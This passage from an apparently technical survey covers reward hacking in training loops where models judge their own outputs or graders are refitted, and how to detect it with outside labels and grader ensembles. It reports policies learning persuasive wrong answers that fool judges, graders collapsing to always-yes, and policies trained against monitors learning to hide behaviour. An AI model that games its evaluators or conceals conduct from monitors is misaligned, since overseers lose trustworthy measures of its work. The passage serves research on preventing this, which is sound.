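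When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The inflation was milder with GPT-4. When the author and judge could read different amounts of the earlier exchange, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that read only one essay at a time also gave scores close to the human ones. In this experiment, the shared history seems to have caused the inflation, and scores from a fresh copy of the same model could be used to detect it.

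Later work that involved training gives less reassuring results. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou then trained the model to make accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

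A rising pass rate could mean that the judge had become more lenient or the answers more persuasive. To find out which, Zhou used the original judge to score wrong answers from before and after a round of training, on a subset of 128 questions. It passed 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Because the judge was the same, the increase came from changes in the answers. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points.

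How far a judge can overstate accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy and f the share of wrong answers that pass, then

pass rate − a ≤ (1 − a) · f ≤ 1 − a,

because the judge can pass at most all the correct answers. With an accuracy of 20.9%, the gap can't exceed 79.1 percentage points, and it reached 73.5. When the model could reason at length before answering, accuracy started at 83.6% and the gap was only 8.6 points. Zhou had deliberately suppressed the policy's reasoning to lower its accuracy, so the main result describes a worst case. The effect also varies by chance: with a Gemma model in both roles, it appeared in three of five runs.

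### When policy and judge share weights

If the judge uses the same weights as the policy, training can change the judge directly. Write θ for the shared weights, π(y) for the probability of answer y and r(y) for its score. Both depend on θ, so the gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇r(y).

The first part makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers that the policy already gives.

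Suppose the policy meets 60% of the requirements in its prompts, and the judge passes 90% of the requirements the policy meets and 30% of those it misses. The average score is 0.66. If the policy met every requirement, the score would rise to 0.90. If the judge instead passed everything, the score would rise to 1.00 even though the answers had not improved.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call this "always-yes collapse". They trained a model to follow instructions such as length limits and banned words, and used the same model to check each requirement. Its score on IFEval, which checks such instructions with fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. When a frozen copy of the initial model was the judge, the policy still scored 73.8% after 200 steps. The runs differ in length, but the comparison suggests that a weak judge alone failed to help, and that the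 judge's changing weights caused the decline.

The researchers then added several safeguards, which gave these results after 100 steps:

| Training set-up | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Outside labels for the judge, three votes per requirement, strong penalty on lenient verdicts | 74.8% |
| Same, with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Same, plus the current policy's answers labelled by the judge's own votes | 76.3% |
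| Same, with eight votes | 77.0% |

Labels from the judge's own votes seem to have helped here, but the judge was also learning from outside labels. The runs were short, so they don't rule out a later decline. A separate, larger judge worked much better and raised the score to 85.0% after 500 steps.

Shared weights don't always cause early failure. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked a model whether its own answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with training on the true answers. A frozen copy of the judge gave similar results. Some of the gain may have little to do with the judge, since *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* notes that even random rewards improve a related Qwen model and recommends testing such methods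 on several models.

When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The answers filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". But accuracy also began to fall under two frozen judges from other model families. Ordinary over-optimisation can produce the same pattern, so the collapse isn't clear evidence that the policy and judge had drifted together.

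Giving the judge the true answer on 10% of the training prompts kept accuracy stable, and 1% was enough to prevent most of the decline. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were needed. If a judge with the true answer gives a wrong answer a 0.01% chance of being correct, the reward is −9.2. If this happens on one prompt in a hundred, the average reward falls by 0.09. Persuasive wording that raises the judge's confidence from 95% to 99% on the other prompts adds only 0.04.

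### A world model trained on its own simulations

A grader of consequences can drift in its predictions even if its scoring rule stays correct. The robot movement described earlier succeeds 30% of the time in reality but 60% of the time in the world model. Refitting the model to its own simulations would leave the estimate near 60%. If developers also discard half the simulated failures in each round because they look implausible, the estimated odds of success double each time, and the estimate rises to 75%, 86% and then 92% while the real rate stays at 30%.

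The world model's internal description of outcomes can drift too. Many world models predict a compressed code for the next state instead of the state itself. If the model also learns the code, it can reduce its error by giving different outcomes similar codes. Suppose the code is +1 for a customer who gets an 8K television and −1 for one who gets a 4K set. If 70% get 8K and the model can't predict which customers will, its best prediction is 0.4 and its average squared error is 0.84. Shrinking the codes to +0.1 and −0.1 cuts the error to 0.0084 without improving the prediction, and leaves the scoring rule almost no way to distinguish the two outcomes.

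The policy influences which differences the model loses. If the policy recommends the same television in nearly every conversation, differences between televisions hardly affect the model's error on new data, and refitting can erase them from the model. One remedy is to train the model to also predict something developers can observe, such as whether the customer returned the television.

The evidence for this route is less direct than for judges. *Qwen-AgentWorld* warns that a language model trained to simulate software can learn to put self-praising phrases into its predictions, because they can raise the score it gets from a judge. In the paper's training setup, part of the reward depends on a rule-based check that the judge can't influence, and the judge sees only the final prediction. The warning covers a simulator and its judge, without an agent learning alongside them, but an agent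 trained in such a simulator would learn from outcomes that had shifted towards what the judge scores highly.

Systems that retrain the world model and policy together can avoid joint drift if they keep collecting real outcomes, as World-VLA-Loop did with its robot recordings. RLHS avoided it by keeping the simulator separate from the assistant's words and training.

### The co-adaptation hypothesis

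*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three general causes of reward hacking. The first is that a reward compresses complex human aims into a simple score, and the second is that strong optimisation finds what the score leaves out. The third is joint drift, or co-adaptation, in which the policy and evaluator often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them.

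Their paper is a survey without new experiments, and the work it cites only partly supports the third claim. The iterated RLHF experiments by Wolf and colleagues took their labels from a fixed gold model, so they could not have shown the policy and grader settling on a mistake of their own. Work on a system called URPO is more relevant. According to Wang and colleagues, URPO could not build a reliable evaluator from self-generated rewards alone and needed outside preference data. The survey also cites monitoring research which found that training a policy against a monitor can teach it to conceal the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

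Wang and colleagues also list co-adaptation among the remedies for reward hacking, because a grader that never changes falls behind the policy. They conclude that the loop needs either outside preference data or a grader trained to resist the policy's latest outputs. Without such a condition, the hypothesis can't predict whether a particular system will improve or drift.

Related evidence comes from agents that learn together with a *skill bank*, a collection of written instructions that the agent consults and revises. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* that these systems tend to keep revisions that help the current policy. The policy and bank therefore become specialised to each other. If the final bank is the best candidate bank for the final policy, replacing it with any other candidate will either leave the result unchanged or make it worse.

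To measure this, the researchers gave policies from successive stages of training the final skill bank, then altered its instructions. They call the loss in success at each stage the "co-evolution fragility curve". Success with the unaltered bank rose in all six settings, and sensitivity to at least one kind of alteration grew significantly in five. In one setting, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning cut success from 50.3% to about 39%. At the end of training, the worst alterations lowered success by 5 to 13 percentage points, erasing 52% to 93% of the bank's benefit.

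The study shows that two parts of a system can come to depend on each other in ways that their joint score doesn't reveal. It doesn't demonstrate joint drift, because a skill bank isn't a grader and the agents did become better at their tasks. A similar test for graders would be to score policies from several stages of training with a reworded rubric, or with a reward model trained from a different random start.

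### Evaluators that evolved and found better agents

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for letting the grader change. The system searches for better agents by repeatedly editing their code, and it also edits the evaluators that guide the search, such as a reviewer that accepts or rejects code changes.

The search runs in stages, and the evaluator stays fixed within each one. At the end of each stage, a new evaluator can replace the current one only if it scores higher on a held-out set of cases with known outcomes, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, so it never compares agents graded by different standards.

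This rule limits how much worse the evaluator can become. Suppose each candidate's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the held-out cases. The winner's measured accuracy is at least as high as the old evaluator's. In the worst case, the measurements overestimate the winner by η and underestimate the old evaluator by η, so a replacement can lower true accuracy by at most 2η.

On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the best coding agent from the search with a changing reviewer solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search with fixed evaluation. The search also ran the coding agents against the benchmark's own tests. Outside labels thus constrained both the reviewer and the agents, and the changing reviewer added information to an already sound signal.

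The results are less clear for tasks without such tests. For mathematical proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three automatic graders, against 4.07 for an existing hand-built system. That lead was small compared with the uncertainty, and it disappeared without the grader that had evolved together with the agent, when the agent scored 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08. The agent still did better than the one from the fixed-evaluator search, which scored 3.60.

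For scientific papers, the average acceptance rate from a panel of AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. But individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same agent's papers, and no human judged the papers, so we can't tell how much they improved.

The paper-writing experiment also exposed a weakness of a fixed set of known cases. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this in their own system by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions. The added reward makes the reviewer stricter, but it treats the earlier acceptances as mistakes, though some of those papers may have deserved to pass.

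### Detecting joint drift

We can't detect joint drift from scores inside the loop, just as the agent in Everitt and colleagues' model can't detect corruption from observed rewards without further assumptions. If we swap the words "good" and "bad" in the earlier illustration, every score, share of outputs and measure of agreement stays the same, but the run succeeds instead of failing.

Internal scores can still show which part of the system has changed. Developers can save the original policy and grader and score all four combinations. The averages might look like this, in another invented example:

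| | Original grader | Refitted grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy's answers | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Current policy's answers | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The reported score rose from 0.66 to 0.93, but the refitted grader gives the old answers 0.90. Most of the rise therefore comes from refitting the grader. The new grader might be too lenient, or it might have stopped rejecting good answers, and developers need outside labels to find out which.

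The most direct check is to label a fresh sample of the current policy's outputs and compare the labels with the grader's scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a frozen grader on 25,600 answers per training run, using an answer key that the grader never received. The gap between reward and accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy.

Much smaller samples can expose serious drift. Measured accuracy is usually within ten percentage points of the true value with 100 labels, and within five with 400. Either sample would have made Zhou's gap of over 70 points obvious. As with refitting, the sample has to come from the current policy. The labels also shouldn't be used for training or for choosing which version to keep, or the system will start to optimise for them.

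Real outcomes can catch mistakes that human labels share with the grader. For a world model, developers can carry out some of the actions it simulated and compare the real success rate with the predicted one. In the robot example, where the model predicted 92% success and the true rate was 30%, twenty real attempts would produce about six successes instead of about eighteen. Outcomes that take months to appear can't guide every round, but developers can still use them to check whether the faster checks were right.

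A grader that took no part in training is cheaper, but less reliable. Zhou had several other models judge the answers before and after the first round of training. Their error rates in one run imply these overall pass rates:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own model, 4 billion parameters | 72% | 92% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 54% | 58% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 81% | 93% |
| Larger model from the policy's family, 14 billion | 65% | 80% |
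| True accuracy | 21% | 20% |

The Llama judge's pass rate hardly rose, which would have been a reason to investigate, but the Gemma judge's results would have appeared to confirm the improvement. A grader not used in training therefore gives a useful warning when it disagrees, but its agreement is only weak evidence that the improvement is real, because different models can pass the same wrong answers.

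The check worked much better when the judge had to write down its own solution before comparing it with the policy's. On the 128-question subset, a judge that did this passed 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% for a judge that was only told to recompute the answer. A judge that solves the problem independently can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it can't pass wrong answers more often than it fails to solve such problems.

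This judge could solve 93% of the questions, because only the policy's reasoning had been restricted. On harder problems, policy and judge may well make the same mistakes. In a test on programming tasks, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse when it committed to its own solution first, since most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that can be compared exactly, so developers still depend on human labels and real outcomes for essays or advice.

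## Combining several graders

During training, developers can also use several graders, together known as an *ensemble*. Every grader scores each answer, and a formula called the *aggregation rule* combines the scores into one reward. Developers hope that an answer that exploits one grader will score badly with the others.

### Five rules and their breakdown points

Suppose k graders each score an answer, giving r₁ to rₖ. These scores have mean r̄ and standard deviation s, and r₍₁₎ to r₍ₖ₎ are the same scores sorted from lowest to highest.

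| Rule | Formula | Graders out of five that can be arbitrarily wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ = (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k | 0 |
| Minimum | r₍₁₎ | 0, or 4 if graders only ever overrate |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | r̄ − λs | 0 |
| Median | The middle score, r₍₃₎ for five graders | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | Mean of the scores left after dropping the t highest and t lowest | t |

The *breakdown point* is the largest share of graders that can be arbitrarily wrong without making the combined score arbitrarily wrong. It is zero for the mean, since one grader's score can move the mean by any amount, and two fifths for the median of five graders' scores.

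Suppose an answer deserves a score of about 0.25, and the five graders make one of three mistakes. The table uses λ = 1 and t = 1.

| Rule | Scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.3, 10 | Scores 0.2, 0.3, 10, 10, 10 | Scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.3, −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.21 | 6.10 | −1.79 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | −10 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −1.69 | 1.32 | −5.90 |
| Median | 0.30 | 10 | 0.25 |
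| Trimmed mean | 0.28 | 6.77 | 0.25 |

With five graders, one corrupted score has little effect on the median, whether it is too high or too low. If three graders make the same error and score an answer too high, the median is too high as well, but the minimum is still accurate because the other two graders are right. If all five graders give the answer 10, every rule returns 10.

With the minimum, one overly harsh grader is enough to reject a good answer. If each of five graders independently rejects 5% of good answers by mistake, the minimum rejects 23% of them and the median about 0.1%. With ten graders, the minimum rejects 40%. Developers sometimes accept these mistaken rejections because training pushes the policy towards overrated answers, whereas a good answer that one grader underrates is only a missed opportunity.

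Subtracting the standard deviation can also lower an answer's reward because one grader scored it very high, as with the −1.69. If one of k graders gives a score M far above the others, the mean is roughly M/k and the standard deviation roughly M√(k − 1)/k. With five graders, an extremely high score therefore raises the reward if λ is below 0.5 and lowers it if λ is above 0.5.

A softer version of the minimum avoids this. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the reward

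−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β sets how pessimistic the rule is. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. With β = 1, the scores with a single 10 combine to 0.48. The scores with a single −10 combine to −8.4, so a harsh grader still has close to a veto.

All five rules reduce random error. If the graders' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the error of the combined score has a standard deviation of 0.45 for the mean, 0.48 for the trimmed mean, 0.54 for the median and 0.67 for the minimum. Asking one grader several times would reduce random error just as well. Using several graders also helps with errors that recur in one grader but differ between graders.

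The graders' scores must also be on a common scale. Training on comparisons doesn't set a reward model's zero point, so one grader might score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring grader, while the mean would only shift by a constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

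### Why independence decides the matter

Suppose each grader's error has variance τ² and the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ. The sum of k errors contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so the error of the mean has variance

[kτ² + k(k − 1)ρτ²]/k² = τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

For k = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.68τ². A hundred graders would reduce it only to 0.604τ², and it can't fall below 0.6τ² however many are added. Five such graders reduce the variance as much as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent ones would.

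Optimisation makes this worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, quality and error were both standard normal. Now let 60% of the error variance be common to all graders. The winning answer then has, on average:

| Grader | True quality | Shared error in its score | Other error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 2.29 | 1.37 | 0.92 |
| Mean of five, ρ = 0.6 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
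| Mean of five, independent | 2.96 | 0 | 0.59 |

Choosing the answer with the highest mean score from five correlated graders gives a better answer than choosing with one grader, but the graders' shared error on the chosen answer is larger. Averaging removes most of the errors specific to individual graders, so a high score is more likely to come from an error they all make.

A low average correlation isn't enough for safety either. Suppose each of five graders gives a score of 10 to 1% of answers, all bad. A tenth of each grader's errors are on answers that fool all five, and the rest occur independently. The correlation between two graders' errors is only 0.1. Yet if developers pick the answer with the highest minimum score, they will pick one that fooled all five graders 63% of the time with 1,000 candidates and over 99.99% of the time with 10,000.

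*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, gains on the proxy carry over to the true reward. The paper uses this result to explain why averaging reward models helps. But by the variance formula, adding graders can't remove the error they share, and disagreement within the ensemble can't reveal it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that estimating the risk from shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

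### The experiments of 2023

Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles of reward models and reached different conclusions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. They trained five graders on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Most of these graders had 44 million parameters. They ran the main experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between people.

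The experiments combined the graders' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single grader, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

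Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of strength 0.01. A single grader needed a strength of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels, the variance between the five graders' scores for the policy's answers grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting errors that only some of the graders made.

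This set-up favoured ensembles. The labels were flipped at random, so the flips didn't give the graders a shared bias, and much of each grader's error depended on its seed. Real raters can share a preference for long or confident answers, and every grader would learn that preference.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences for summaries and chat answers, and on a third task that rewarded factual summaries. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

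The graders had similar accuracy on ordinary comparisons but often disagreed when used for selection. Two graders with different pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. With best-of-n on the summaries, a larger T5 model then judged how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy:

| Grader, at the largest size | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single grader | 85.3% |
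| Mean of five with different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The rule for combining the graders' scores mattered less than what made the graders differ. The mean was usually the best rule or close to the best, and the minimum did worse overall than the other rules.

Reinforcement learning still found errors common to all the graders. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy on the mean of five graders with different pretraining, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Each grader rewarded these habits, so combining the graders didn't help. The researchers suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training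 data their graders can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preferences as the graders. Judgements from PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences, showed more reward hacking. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can therefore overstate how well the ensemble works.

Scoring every answer with five graders also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including one shared network with several output layers and ensembles whose members differ only in small sets of added weights (LoRA). It cites a comparison in which the LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate output layers. Another design averages the weights of several graders into one model. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single grader, but disagreement between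 graders can no longer be measured.

### Language models often make the same mistakes

Graders built on models from different companies may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the one with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

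In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

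The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones by the formula above. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods access to the correct answers. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, although many of these items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them.

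Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the measurement with more recent models. The judges chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
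| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies made fewer errors but shared more of them. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of independent judges, but the majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest judges alone. A developer who looked only at independence would choose the less accurate panel for ordinary pairs.

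The average correlation can also hide a group of judges that share a bias. In another test, Hossain and colleagues reversed 20% of the reference labels, choosing pairs where the reversal would make judges biased by answer order wrong. Measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made ten judges look like 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4. But only 79% of the verdicts supported by at least three quarters of the judges were now correct. A filter that counted only the support from judges outside the biased group raised this to 81%. When errors were only weakly shared, the filter did slightly worse than ordinary voting.

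Using different types of grader doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with graders it calls decision models and found that the two made correlated errors.

These studies tested judges on answers that no policy had optimised against them. Besides their single-judge runs, Rentschler and Roberts trained a mathematics policy against four judges: the policy itself and three frozen models from other families. The reward was the average log probability that the judges gave to "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. Averaging log probabilities heavily penalises an answer that any one judge is almost sure is wrong, so the policy had probably learned to write wrong answers that all four judges accepted.

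### Pessimistic and adversarially trained graders

The minimum of five graders is pessimistic only about the errors on which those five differ. A more ambitious approach looks for the most pessimistic grader that still fits the training comparisons. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their version PET. It adjusts a reward model r to minimise

(r's average score for its own best-of-n choices) − (r's average score for reference answers) + β · (prediction loss on the comparisons).

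At each step, PET picks the answers that the current grader scores highest and lowers their scores relative to the reference answers. The last term keeps the grader consistent with the human labels. If an answer scores highly only because the grader extrapolated badly, PET can lower its score with little effect on the fit to those labels. If the comparisons show that people prefer such answers, lowering the score increases the loss.

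On a summarisation task, best-of-n with the adjusted grader beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary grader. Reinforcement learning also produced good summaries without a KL penalty, although the policy moved far from its starting point. So a large divergence isn't harmful if the grader is reliable on the answers the policy ends up giving. However, PET's guarantee covers only policies whose answers resemble the data, and a bias shared by the human raters would remain because the comparisons support it.

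Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for a grader's errors before the real policy does. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two graders:

1. An attacking policy trains to write answers that the first grader scores highly and the second scores very low.
2. The researchers keep answers on which the two graders disagree unusually strongly.
3. They add about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer as the better one and an attacking answer as the worse one.
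4. They train a new grader from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some high-scoring answers had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. Policies could train against the repaired graders for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

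Adv-RM assumes that the second grader is right when the two disagree strongly. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold reward model. Disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 on the attacking policy's answers, but at only −0.05 on ordinary answers. Subtracting disagreement from every score therefore adds noise to ordinary training, while very strong disagreement is a useful warning. The attack can't find an answer that both graders overrate, because such an answer gives it no disagreement to maximise.

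### Ensembles of world models

An ensemble of world models reveals disagreement about consequences rather than values. Suppose five world models predict what happens if a customer who needs an 8K television buys Option A. Three predict an 8K set, which scores 1, and two predict a 4K set, which scores −1. The mean reward is 0.2 and the minimum is −1, so the disagreement correctly signals a risk. But if the scoring rule counts every sale as a success, all five predictions score 1. Adding world models can't correct that scoring rule, nor can adding scoring rules correct a false prediction about the television.

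Developers should also score each model's predicted outcome and then combine the scores, rather than average the predictions and score the result. If half the models predict that a robot passes an obstacle on the left and half predict that it passes on the right, the average prediction has the robot hitting the obstacle.

Methods that combine several models also need to separate disagreement between the models from chance in the world. Suppose five models all correctly give an action a 50% chance of success. If we sample one outcome from each, the five outcomes will usually include both successes and failures, and their minimum will be a success only 3% of the time. Comparing the models' predicted probabilities, or averages over many samples from each, avoids penalising the action for uncertainty that no model could remove.

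Coste and colleagues describe such ensembles as especially popular in reinforcement learning with world models, where they help the agent avoid states that the data don't cover. Agents also use disagreement between ensemble members to choose what to explore. The uncertainty penalties described earlier are an example of the first use. RENEW's way of choosing questions resembles the second, and it worked better than choosing them at random.

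The same idea has worked less well for values. Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement between reward models to choose which comparisons to label, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that this did no better than choosing at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note one proposed explanation, that the reward models shared a pretrained model. World models may also share the same gaps if they all learned from the same recordings. The evidence doesn't show that world models are generally better suited to ensembles, since RENEW's mazes were far simpler than human preferences. Still, developers can often settle a disagreement about consequences by trying the action, while a disagreement about values needs someone to judge the result.

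### Keeping retrained graders different

Fixed graders tend to disagree more as the policy trains. Eisenstein and colleagues found that graders' rankings of the policy's answers became less similar during training. Retraining the graders can reverse this, because developers usually train them all on the same new answers and labels.

Suppose five graders each have an error variance of 1, of which 0.6 is common to all, for example because the raters share a bias. Each refit halves the individual part of every grader's error but leaves the shared part unchanged.

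| Refits | Error variance of one grader | Correlation | Equivalent independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Every grader has become more accurate, so their growing agreement does not prove that they have drifted together. But the ensemble now behaves almost like a single grader, and a policy that exploits the remaining error will cause almost no disagreement. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly graders converge in this way in practice. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before policy training and left open whether ensembles help as much when graders are retrained. Wolf and colleagues combined graders from successive rounds, but those graders were all built on the same pretrained model.

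Developers have several ways to keep graders different:

- **Different pretraining.** This has the best direct evidence, from the comparison by Eisenstein and colleagues, but it is expensive and didn't prevent shared reward hacks. Choosing models from different companies is cheaper, but often leaves strong correlations.
- **Different random seeds.** These helped in the 2023 experiments with artificial labels. For judges that share a base model, the benefit can be tiny: Hossain and colleagues added a second judge that differed only in its training seed, and the panel gained the equivalent of 0.11 independent judges.
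- **Different training data.** Giving each grader its own raters or its own part of the policy's answers should reduce shared estimation errors. But each grader then learns from less data, and Coste and colleagues avoided splitting theirs because smaller datasets gave less accurate graders.
- **Different criteria.** One grader can check facts while another checks style. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that a policy may then settle on whichever criterion is easier to satisfy. In one of its examples, correctness-like quality made up 90% of the true reward. Rules that treated both scores equally first raised the true reward and then pushed it towards 0.19, when 0.83 was available. A rule anchored on the more trusted score kept the gain.

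Developers can also leave one grader out of both training and refitting, so that it can't adapt to the policy's latest answers. The result with PaLM 2 suggests choosing a grader that hasn't learned from the same preferences as the others.

Developers have to measure whether any of these methods has worked, using outside labels on the current policy's answers, and repeat the measurement after each refit. Suppose two graders each misjudge 10% of answers. Among 400 labelled answers, both would be wrong on about four if their errors were independent, but on about 26 if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.
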